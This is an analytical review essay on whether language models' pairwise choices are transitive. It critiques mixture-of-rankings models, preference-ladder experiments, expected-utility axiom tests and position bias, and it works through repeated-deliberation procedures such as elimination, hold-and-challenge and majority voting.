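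The researchers fixed the order by always putting the option with the lower number in their list first, or always second. The violations they found within a fixed order could therefore come partly from position bias. Their pooled data are a better check because they contain both orders equally. If the bias is constant, averaging the two orders gives a probability that still rises with the gap in scores, so the bias can't cause a violation. But the pooled data also mix four wordings. Fixing the wording and averaging the two orders would control for both wording and position.

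The labels are also a problem, because each pair kept the same two letters throughout. The researchers describe a check for label effects but didn't run it.

The simulations also rely on a fitted curve that approximates the probability of one option beating another from only the gap between their Borda counts. Suppose one option beats all 49 others and a second beats all but the first. Their Borda counts are 1 and 0.98, a gap of only 0.02, yet the first always beats the second. Two options in the middle of the list may have the same gap and win about equally often against each other. The curve gives both pairs the same probability, even though a single ranking with noise could produce both results. The researchers report no test of how often their method wrongly rejects a single ranking when the data were simulated from one.

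All of this probably can't explain the largest deficits, and the single-ranking model probably fails in many of these cases. But the test doesn't support the paper's claim to have ruled out all single-ranking models under any independent noise.

### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer follows one of up to five sets of scores, which they call components. The model uses component k with probability πₖ. Within that component, it tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model. The probability of choosing i over j is therefore

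P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

where θᵢₖ is the score of option i in component k, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The coin toss represents hard dilemmas in which a language model says it is picking at random.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model mixes the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal weights and makes 10% of its choices by tossing a fair coin. In the other 90%, the scores are so far apart that the higher-ranked option always wins. Two of the three rankings place A above B, so the model picks A over B with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65. The same holds for B over C and for C over A.

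The researchers summarise how many components a model needs with an effective number calculated from the weights. Two components with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. The table gives this number for each model and task. The figure in parentheses is the median excess deficit, in percentage points, within a fixed wording and order.

| Model | Moral Machine | Isotopes | Jokes | Cities |
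|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.1) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (4.1) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (3.1) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 1.0 (7.7) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 4.5 (5.5) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) |
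| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 3.0* (not listed) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. The values of 4.9 are also uncertain because the method allows at most five components and, in tests on simulated data, recovers them less accurately when there are five.

#### Predicting new pairs

A model with more parameters can fit the data it was given better without being right, so the researchers tested the mixture on new pairs. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without the coin toss. Its advantage was largest for isotopes and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

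A high component count doesn't guarantee better predictions. The paper attributes the small gains to the models having close to one component on jokes and cities, but its own estimates are well above one for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities.

Several components can also improve predictions without having conflicting rankings. Bradley–Terry assumes a particular curve for converting score gaps into probabilities. If the true curve has another shape, components with the same ranking but different score gaps can approximate it. A fairer comparison would be with a single ranking and a flexible curve, like the one the researchers fitted for their first test.

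#### Moral priorities and a misplaced city

The components are easiest to interpret in the Moral Machine task. Gemma 4 31B has one component, which spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. People's answers in the original experiment split into three. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's. Another, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and people who obey the law at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third resembles neither. The human data pool many people's votes, so we would expect more than one ranking, and it's encouraging that the method finds them.

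Gemma 3 12B has two components that match neither of the main human ones. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. This pattern is hard to describe as a system of values, so a component can fit well without being a moral outlook.

The same method finds several components in factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st in its main component but third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41%. About 14% of the triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. (An appendix lists a rate of 42% for this model on the same task, with no explanation for the difference.) Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion".

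A model can fail the single-ranking test because it is confused about just one item. Suppose a model picks Phoenix over Boston 95% of the time, but treats Denver as larger than both in 41% of its answers and smaller than both in 59%. It then picks Boston over Denver, and Phoenix over Denver, 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 95% for Phoenix over Denver, so the model fails the test.

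The researchers attribute the components in moral tasks to conflicting values and those in factual tasks to confusion. But this distinction comes from the subject of the questions, since the fitted model looks the same in both cases. A language model could be as confused about what "executive" implies in a moral dilemma as it is about Denver in a factual question.

### Violations without several rankings

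The fitted mixture has a single component in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine. Yet Gemma's choices on this task violate strong stochastic transitivity in all eight combinations of wording and order, by a median of 3.3 points more than the simulations predict. A mixture with one component always satisfies this condition, so it can't explain the violations.

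The excess deficit averages 3.3 points in the eight cases with one component, compared with 4.1 points in the other cases listed, so one-component cases aren't rare and their violations aren't unusually small. If conflicting rankings were the main cause, we would expect a larger difference.

Position bias might explain part of this. It can create violations within each order that mostly cancel when the orders are pooled. The researchers appear to have fitted the mixture only to pooled data, since they report no fit within a single wording and order. Their method also favours mixtures with few components, so it may miss weak conflicts between rankings.

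When the method finds several components, nothing outside the choices confirms them, as the researchers acknowledge. Pairwise choices alone often can't identify the rankings behind them. For example, a model that tosses a coin for every pair has the same choice probabilities as one that follows ABC half the time and CBA the other half. The Bradley–Terry curve helps separate such cases, but only if the assumption behind it is correct. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

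They suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. A tester could also ask about several pairs within one answer. If DeepSeek-R1 is using the ranking that puts Denver third, it should favour Denver over most other cities throughout that answer. Asking about each pair separately wouldn't show this, because the model may use a different ranking each time. However, a model might stay consistent within an answer just to match what it has already written, so the tester would need to compare the rankings across many separate answers.

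### Two findings that pull apart

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted any mixture of rankings. The other 47 conflict with the explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose, because their model is itself a mixture of rankings. A Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to drawing random scores for the options and ranking them by score for each choice, and a coin toss is an even mixture of a ranking and its reverse.

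The studies set very different standards. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, which can be true even if both predictions are poor. Wasson and colleagues asked whether some mixture of rankings matches all 21 probabilities in a set almost exactly. Their paper uses a symbol for the permitted error but never gives its value, so we can't tell how small a mismatch counts as a failure.

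Wasson and colleagues also tested different models. Theirs were larger systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and included none of the seven open-weight models. They read the first token with reasoning switched off, whereas Chawla and colleagues sampled answers and let the reasoning models finish reasoning first. A model that reasons may settle early on one consideration, for example that the child should live, and choose accordingly, so each answer could follow one ranking. With a first-token reading, the model has not written anything that could commit it to a ranking, and it may be combining several considerations at once, like May's students.

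But this can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B answer without a reasoning trace, and the mixture model still finds several components for Qwen on all four tasks and for Gemma on the Moral Machine.

Presentation order is a more likely cause. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, so position bias could decide the close pairs. In the earlier example with a bias of 6, the three links of the cycle sum to 2.64, above the limit of 2, even though the model has only one ranking. If we average the two orders, the sum in the same direction falls to 1.82 and a mixture becomes possible. Chawla and colleagues pooled both orders and all four wordings before fitting their model, which makes a mixture easier to fit.

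The averages from Wasson and colleagues support the same conclusion, since four of their five models fitted a mixture after averaging. But they also averaged over six groups of situations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of presentation order. For the open-weight models, a tester could check the sums around triples within each wording, averaged over both presentation orders. If these sums rarely exceed 2, several rankings remain a possible explanation, but if they often do, the models are probably combining criteria within each answer.

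So far, the evidence against a single ranking with equal noise on every option is stronger than the evidence for several rankings. The mixture model may be a useful summary of the choices even if no language model contains the rankings it describes.

### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a much more general claim in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He argues that the way language models work guarantees intransitive preferences, whatever their training data or size. His argument runs roughly as follows:

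1. A language model is a next-word predictor. Given a text, it calculates how likely each word is to come next, and its output reflects these probabilities.
2. When someone asks it to choose between two actions, it therefore selects the description that is more likely to follow the question.
3. An ideally rational agent instead selects the action with the higher expected value. That value belongs to the action and doesn't depend on which alternative the question mentions.
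4. The probability of a description depends on the whole question, and probabilities of this kind cannot always match an ordering by value.
5. The model's preferences are therefore intransitive, and a trader can exploit them with a money pump.

The first three steps describe a real difference. "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" are three separate texts, and the definition of prediction doesn't require the probabilities after one to be consistent with those after another. In some cases, accurate prediction requires a cycle. If a third of the writers in the training data hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a perfect predictor of their answers will assign a probability of 2/3 to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

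A next-word predictor can have transitive preferences, so this argument fails. If all the training data came from one writer who always chose according to the ranking ABC, a perfect predictor of that writer would have transitive choice probabilities. More generally, a program could store a score θ for each option and answer "A or B?" with "A" with probability σ(θ_A − θ_B). It would still be a next-word predictor, and it would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Training with human feedback or other rewards also changes a model's probabilities, so they no longer have to match how often people write each answer.

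A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. An ideally rational agent would have to be consistent for every possible set of options and every description of them, and a real model will probably fail somewhere in so large a range. But this prediction is based on imperfect training, so it could apply equally to a system that doesn't predict words.

The argument is even weaker when the model reasons before answering. Suppose the model first writes that A is worth 90, B 70 and C 50, and then names the option with the higher number. The most likely next word is then the name of the more valuable option, so the contrast between probability and value in steps 2 and 3 disappears. If the model writes the same numbers whenever it compares these options, its choices will be transitive.

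Goldstein could reply that the model also produces the numbers by predicting words, and that they may change from one question to the next. This is true, and a model that values A at 90 against B but at 40 against C can still produce a cycle. This means that reasoning doesn't guarantee transitive choices, but not that cycles are inevitable. Only experiments can establish whether models write consistent values in practice.

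## Whether reasoning before each answer reduces cycles

The simplest way to let a model deliberate is to have it reason once before each choice, with each pair presented in a separate conversation. The evidence is mixed for models that judge text. gpt-oss-120b was more consistent in Sage when it reasoned more, but GPT-4-Turbo produced roughly twice as many cycles when it explained each verdict before giving it. Two studies from 2026 compared models with and without reasoning on other kinds of choices.

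### Seven versions of each outcome

A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. A model that prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+ has a cycle.

The researchers took outcomes from the test by Mazeika and colleagues and kept those with a property that could become stronger or weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, which formed a seven-rung "ladder" with the original. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary from the lab of two of the researchers, gives an example where the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On the lowest rung, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest, the most intense happiness of their life.

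GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders. It chose one rung from every pair in both orders, judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and ranked all seven rungs at once. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

They compared every rung with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, such as saving one alligator from death. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with one of these outcomes gives a curve of seven win rates, from the worst rung to the best, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. The main measure is the share of curves that never fall as the rungs improve.

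### Results with reasoning off and on

The researchers tested six models in both settings. In the table, each cell gives the result with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.854 → 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.933 → 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.913 → 0.939 |
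| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 0.942 → 0.961 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 0.891 → 0.953 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 0.942 → 0.952 |

With reasoning, the three GPT-5.4 models gained 17 to 33 points on the main measure. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-size GPT-5.4 did without it, and Mini beat the full-size model both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that larger models are more coherent. But only this family made large gains. Opus and Nemotron improved by 4 and 2 points, while GLM got worse by 9.

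Other models had only one setting. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning, and Ministral 3B scored 58.2%. Mistral Small scored 59.8% with reasoning. GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no chat training, scored lowest, at 10.1%. The researchers scored it from its token probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so its curves may have had more chances to fall.

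The last column of the table comes from a test of whether a rung's position predicts the model's choices. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the 210 comparisons and used it to predict the rest. The formula gives each fixed outcome its own strength and raises the log-odds of choosing the ladder option by the same amount at every step. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the formula gives a higher probability to every trial in which the model chose the ladder option than to any trial in which it didn't.

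Across all 16 configurations, the score averaged 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the rung numbers. For 95% of ladders, the score was significantly higher with the real numbers than with the shuffled ones. Reasoning raised the score of all six models in the table, but it sometimes raised the shuffled score too. The gap between the real and shuffled scores grew for four models and shrank for Mini and Nemotron. For those two, the higher score may only mean that differences between the fixed outcomes became easier to predict.

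### What a falling curve shows

A curve can fall without containing a cycle. If a model picks rung 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and rung 5 over the alligator 85% of the time, it still prefers both rungs to the alligator, so its majority choices fit a ranking. A cycle appears if the win rate drops from above 50% to below it, for example from 55% to 45%. The model then prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the alligator, and the alligator to rung 5.

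Ajayi and colleagues give a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 as an example of a failure. This dip turns a tie into a slight preference for the fixed outcome, which violates weak stochastic transitivity but isn't a cycle of strict preferences. The share of curves that fall is therefore only an upper limit on the share with a majority cycle. Reasoning lowered this limit from 74.7% to 41.8% for Nano, but we don't know how many cycles there were with or without reasoning.

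Even a small dip can show that a model's choices don't come from a mixture of rankings. If the model always picks rung 5 over rung 4, rung 5 must be higher in every ranking it uses. Any of those rankings that puts rung 4 above the alligator also puts rung 5 above it, so the model should pick rung 5 over the alligator at least as often as it picks rung 4. In the example, it picks rung 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and rung 5 only 85% of the time. The probabilities around the loop sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.15 = 2.05, just above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings.

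This applies only if the dip is in the model's choice probabilities and not just sampling noise. Suppose the true probabilities for two neighbouring rungs are 0.50 and 0.55. With 20 independent answers for each, the better rung will have the lower win rate about a third of the time. A consistent model could therefore fail often when its preferences are weak.

But the researchers set the temperature to zero, so repeated answers to the same question may have been nearly identical. The 20 answers would then give little more information than two, one for each order, and most win rates would be 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, which suggests that many of the dips were large.

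#### Curves that stay flat

The measure is also lenient because a flat curve never falls and so gets a perfect score. A model that always picks the option named first gets a perfect score because its win rate is exactly one half on every rung. A model that always saves the alligator does too, although it may consistently prefer the animal's life to any ten minutes of happiness.

Reasoning seems to have made more curves flat. The share of curves with a statistically significant rise dropped for all six models, though most did better on the main measure. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus's curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% never fell and had no significant rise.

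Nano is the only model whose figures prove that reasoning produced more curves that both rise significantly and never fall. With reasoning, 23.2% of its curves had no significant rise, so at least 35.0% must have met both conditions, compared with at most 25.3% without reasoning. For the other models, the whole improvement could come from flatter curves.

Another of the researchers' metrics measures how close each curve is to one that moves in only one direction. Small dips barely lower the score, so their example with the dip from 0.50 to 0.48 still scores above 0.999 out of 1. Reasoning raised the average score from 0.853 to 0.928 for Nano and by smaller amounts for Mini, GPT-5.4 and Opus, but lowered it slightly for Nemotron and GLM. However, a curve that falls all the way from the best win rate to the worst also gets a perfect score.

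An appendix defines two measures that could separate large reversals from small ones, but the paper's tables list no results for them. One counts drops between neighbouring rungs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. The other counts curves that cross between significantly above and significantly below one half more than once. The second measure would miss a curve that crosses only once, from above to below, although one such drop is enough for a cycle. To find out whether reasoning reduces cycles, a tester would need to count these drops from above one half to below it directly.

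### Other explanations for the improvement

The two settings differed in both reasoning mode and prompt. With reasoning off, the prompt included an instruction to answer with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, it included instructions to take time, reason and end with an answer in a fixed format. A tester could separate the effects of the prompt and the mode by trying both prompts in both modes.

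With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models also had an output limit of 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models, so the largest gains occurred under the tightest limits. If the limit included hidden reasoning, it may have cut off some answers before the final choice. The researchers excluded answers they couldn't parse, so the remaining answers may have come from easier comparisons.

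Another concern with the audit is that models wrote and checked the ladders. Opus 4.6, which wrote them, also got the highest score, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as the GPT-5.4 models. However, the tested models mostly agreed with the intended order, picking the better rung in an average of 97% of direct comparisons.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 ordered every rung correctly on 70 of the 100 ladders, but only 41.3% of its curves never fell. So at least 28.7% of all its curves fell despite a correctly ordered ladder. With reasoning, it ordered 85 ladders correctly, and the same calculation gives at least 26.4%. Badly ordered ladders therefore can't explain all the failures in either setting.

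The audit was less successful at checking that each step changed only one property. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed in the set, so at least 91 of the final 100 may have steps that change something else. A cycle in these ladders still violates transitivity, whatever the reason for each preference. But the extra differences may explain how some cycles arise, if they matter in one comparison and not in another.

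The researchers also found that reasoning helped more on some subjects than on others. For GPT-5.4, the share of curves that never fall rose from 56% to 90% for outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. They conclude that reasoning brings out values a model already has and doesn't create new ones. But the comparison uses only four ladders for life and species and one for religion, where the rise is a difference of one curve out of 30.

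### The axioms of expected utility

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity and three other axioms. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy all four, we can give each outcome a utility number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
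| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | Ask the same question in both orders and check that the choice stays the same |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Ask about all three pairs of a triple |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Compare $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10, raise the chance of $30 in steps, and check that the choice switches only once |
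| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Compare two gambles before and after adding the same third gamble to both |

Tak and colleagues tested several families of models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and found that models complied with axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned first. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes the improvement as substantial. Tak and colleagues chart the rates for each axiom without listing the numbers, so it's hard to compare the effect on transitivity with the results of other studies.

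The transitivity test also seems easy to pass. In one example, the model compares three acts in pairs and says which is morally better: telling a lie that saves someone's life, telling the truth, or staying silent. Telling the truth and staying silent both lead to the person's death. Most people would choose the lie over either alternative, and a model that does the same cannot form a cycle, however it ranks the other two.

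The order of the options makes this triple even easier to pass, because a model that always answered "A", or always "B", would produce a perfect ranking. A model that always answered "Indifferent" would also pass. The completeness test would detect the models that always answered "A" or "B", so a transitivity score needs to be reported with the completeness result.

The questions on continuity and independence also told the model to maximise its money, so a model that reasons can calculate the expected value of each option and apply the same rule every time. Better compliance on these questions is good evidence that reasoning improves calculation, but weaker evidence that it makes choices consistent when the model has to decide what matters.

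Some unusual patterns appeared even with reasoning:

- **Buying and selling:** the smaller Qwen3 model stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of what people usually do. If it would sell a mug for $5 and buy it back for $6, it would lose a dollar each time.
- **Unknown odds:** it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one.
- **Delays:** its fitted choices implied that it needed less compensation for a longer wait. The larger Qwen3 model didn't have this problem.

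The researchers restricted these tests to reasoning models, so the results can't show whether reasoning reduced the problems or caused them.

### Why separate reasoning can leave a cycle

Reasoning should reduce cycles that come from careless errors. If a model has a single underlying ranking and its errors are independent, cutting its error rate from 10% to 2% would lower the share of cyclic triples from about 9% to about 2%.

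But a model can also produce a cycle without such errors. Suppose it compares three flats with the following ratings out of 3.

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the model decides each pair by its largest difference, it picks A over B because A is much cheaper, B over C because B is much larger, and C over A because C has a much better location. Each answer has a sensible justification, as in Wasson and colleagues' example of the three military targets, but the three answers together form a cycle.

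More careful reasoning wouldn't necessarily reduce cycles, because the model would find the same large difference each time. It might even strengthen them. If the model picked each of these winners 60% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it, the sum of the three probabilities around the cycle would rise from 1.8 to 2.85. A mixture of rankings could produce a sum of 1.8 but not 2.85.

To avoid the cycle, the model would have to weigh price, size and location the same way in all three comparisons. With equal weights, for example, the flats tie at 6 points each. But when each comparison takes place in a new conversation, the model has no access to the weights it used before. Its training may still lead it to reason the same way each time, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

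If, as Chawla and colleagues propose, the model draws one of several rankings for each answer, cycles may remain even when it reasons first. Reasoning could help it follow the drawn ranking without error, but the next answer may follow a different one. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned before answering in their experiment and still had some of the highest numbers of components.

Examples of reasoning in *Sparks of Rationality* show that a model's criterion for choosing can be unsettled. When Qwen3 was asked to choose between $20 and $30, its reasoning turned to whether an AI can receive money at all and ended with a decision to respond "Indifferent", but the final line was "Answer: B", meaning the $30. On a question about $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it repeatedly reconsidered possible interest rates before answering "Indifferent". The model could easily settle on a different consideration when one of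 these options appears in another pair.

#### Choosing and pricing gambles

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that measured how much separate answers still disagree after reasoning. The experiment tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble had a higher chance of a smaller payoff. The models chose between the two gambles and, in separate conversations, gave a selling price for each.

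In the main format, the models' choices were inconsistent with their prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. The rate fell for all four models. In most inconsistent cases, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people tend to do.

A model's prices for two gambles and its choice between them can form a cycle if each price is the amount the model considers equal in value to the gamble. Suppose it prices the riskier gamble at $9 and the safer one at $7, but chooses the safer one. It then prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, considers the riskier one as good as $9, prefers $9 to $7, and considers $7 as good as the safer gamble. But the mismatch may arise because pricing and choosing are different kinds of question, so it doesn't show that direct choices alone would form a cycle.

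The experimenter also calculated the minimum disagreement that random variation could not explain. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices must disagree in at least 45% of cases, however we pair the answers. This minimum fell from 34.2% to 27.1%, while total disagreement fell by 17.7 points. More than half of the improvement therefore came from disagreement that random variation could explain, and most of the systematic disagreement remained.

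The experiment changed each company's reasoning setting as a whole, and answers were about ten times as long on average at the highest setting, so we can't attribute the improvement to the reasoning alone. But Gemini also improved, even though its visible answers didn't get longer.

Andrews cites research on a similar problem in forecasting, in which models gave separate probabilities for logically related events, such as an event and its negation. Even models that used extended reasoning often gave inconsistent probabilities.

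#### Position bias after reasoning

Reasoning may not remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing between investments. The estimated bias, which is zero for a model unaffected by position, rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Choices also generally became more deterministic. These models are much smaller than current leading ones, but the result is a good reason to keep testing both orders of the options when reasoning is on.

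If a cycle remains, a tester can repeat its three comparisons several times with the options in both orders and read the reasoning. Careless errors should mostly disappear from the majority choices. If the same cycle returns and the model gives different reasons in each comparison, shifting criteria are a more likely cause than careless errors. The written reasoning may not have determined the choice, as Qwen3's answer about the $30 suggests, so the tester could check this explanation by asking the model to use only one of the stated criteria in all three comparisons and seeing whether the cycle disappears.

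## When repeated deliberation can settle a cycle

When a model reasons about each pair in a separate conversation, nothing makes its comparisons consistent. Repeated deliberation might make them consistent, because the model can build on its last comparison or review its earlier choices. The table defines five forms of repeated deliberation.

| Procedure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Hold and challenge | The model holds one option. In each round, it compares that option with a challenger and holds the winner. |
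| Elimination | Two options meet and the loser drops out for good. The winner meets the next option, until only one is left. |
| Majority | The model answers the same question many times in separate conversations, and the tester takes the most common answer. |
| Review | The tester shows the model all its pairwise choices and asks for one ranking. |
| Advocacy | The model writes the best case for each option, then picks one from the whole set. |

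In the examples below, the cycle is always A over B, B over C and C over A. In the first three procedures, the model has no record of its earlier answers.

### Holding an option against challengers

Suppose each preference in the cycle has a choice probability of 0.9, and the tester draws each challenger at random from the two options the model isn't holding. If the model holds A, it faces B half the time and gives up A with probability 0.1. The other half of the time it faces C and gives up A with probability 0.9. The chance of a change is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The same is true of B and C, so the held option changes in half of the rounds on average, however many rounds there are, and the model holds each option a third of the time in the long run.

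After five rounds, the probability of each option is within one percentage point of a third, regardless of which option the model started with. But the final choice is then only the option the model happens to hold when the tester stops.

The rate of change is one half for a cycle of any strength, and also for a model that flips a coin in every round. A tester has to look at the direction of the changes to tell the two apart. In the 0.9 cycle, nine in ten changes follow the sequence from A to C to B and back to A, compared with half for a coin-flipping model.

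Now suppose the model has a true ranking of A, B, C and picks the higher-ranked option in every pair with probability 0.9. It gives up A in 10% of rounds. When it holds B or C, it returns to A if A is the challenger and wins, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the long run, moves away from A and moves back to it must balance. If a is the share of time the model holds A, then

0.1a = 0.45(1 − a),

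so a is 0.82. The same method gives 13% for B and 5% for C. Even this consistent model changes its held option in 19% of rounds, and two long runs would end on the same option only 69% of the time.

*Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (Laslier and Laslier, 2013) describes this process for any number of options when choices are certain. In the long run, the chooser holds only options in the top cycle, and it holds each of them some of the time. In the earlier four-option example, where D beats C but loses to A and B, a model facing random challengers holds A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%.

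A cycle does less harm when another option beats everything in it. If A beats B, C and D, and those three form a cycle, a model that always chooses the preferred option keeps A once A has come up. If the model chooses the preferred option with probability 0.9 in each comparison, it holds A 75% of the time.

### When to stop

Since even a model with a true ranking keeps switching, the procedure needs a stopping rule. One simple rule is to stop when the held option has survived four rounds in a row. In the 0.9 cycle, this takes 30 rounds on average, the same as with coin flips, so stopping is no evidence that the model has settled on anything.

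A better rule gives more weight to options with a good record. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) proposes such a rule, Winner Stays, designed for recommending items to users. It tracks each option's wins minus its losses. At each meeting, the current holder and a challenger are compared repeatedly. The holder needs a net lead of only one win to stay, while the challenger needs a lead that grows as the procedure goes on. With three options, that lead is 2 at the second meeting, 4 at the third and 28 at the start of the tenth round, where a round is one pass through the challengers.

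This works well if the model has a ranking. If A holds the place at the third meeting and wins each comparison with probability 0.9, the chance that a challenger overtakes it is about 1 in 7,000.

However, Chen and Frazier's guarantee assumes a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, and the 0.9 cycle has none. In that cycle, the option that usually beats the current holder still overtakes it 89% of the time, no matter how large a lead is required. In the tenth round, this takes about 35 comparisons. A tester would see the held option change less and less often and could easily mistake this for the model settling down.

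*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring the procedure to stop and name the true winner with a probability the tester sets in advance. It also assumes a Condorcet winner, so the guarantee doesn't cover a cycle at the top. For a model that might have such a cycle, a safer rule is to accept the held option only if it beats every rival by a clear majority of repeated answers. If no option has done so after a fixed number of rounds, the tester reports no stable choice.

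### Eliminating losers in turn

Elimination always ends, because n options need only n − 1 comparisons. But if the model's choices are certain and form our cycle, the last option to enter always wins, as in the earlier example, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Legislatures face the same problem when they vote on amendments this way, a procedure that *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) calls an Anglo-American agenda. If preferences are transitive, the best option wins whatever the order of the intermediate choices, as Vannucci (2022) notes. This property is called path independence, and Plott (1973) gave several sets of axioms for it in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*.

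With more options, the order can produce a winner that loses most of its comparisons. In the example with D, the order B, A, C, D makes D the winner because each new option beats the one before it. Across all 24 orders, A wins in 10, B and C in 6 each, and D in 2. An option outside the top cycle can never win, so elimination does remove some poor options.

Researchers also use elimination to choose among a model's answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament that selects one of eight candidate solutions in seven comparisons. A strong candidate can meet a difficult opponent and be eliminated early, but the paper reports that this is rarely a problem in practice. Its example is a maths problem with one correct answer, which gives the judge a reason to favour the same candidate in every comparison. When preferences form a cycle, the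 judge may have no such reason to favour one candidate throughout.

In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), the pairings are random and each answer's final score is the average of the scores it received in all its matches. Averaging uses more information than the result of the final match alone, but an answer that loses its first match still gets its score from a single comparison.

### Taking the majority of many answers

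Suppose a model picks A over B with probability q each time, and its answers are independent. The probability that A wins a majority of k answers, where k is odd, is

P(k) = Σ C(k,j) qʲ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above k/2.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows how much two more answers add. Going from 2n + 1 answers to 2n + 3 changes the probability by

C(2n+1, n+1) × (q(1 − q))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1).

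The last factor is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below, so repetition favours whichever answer was already more likely and has no effect if q is exactly one half.

Whether taking the majority of repeated answers removes a cycle depends on what caused it. If the model has a ranking and noise caused the cycle, the majority moves every pair towards that ranking. In the earlier example of a noisy ranking, taking the majority of 101 answers per pair removed almost all the cycles.

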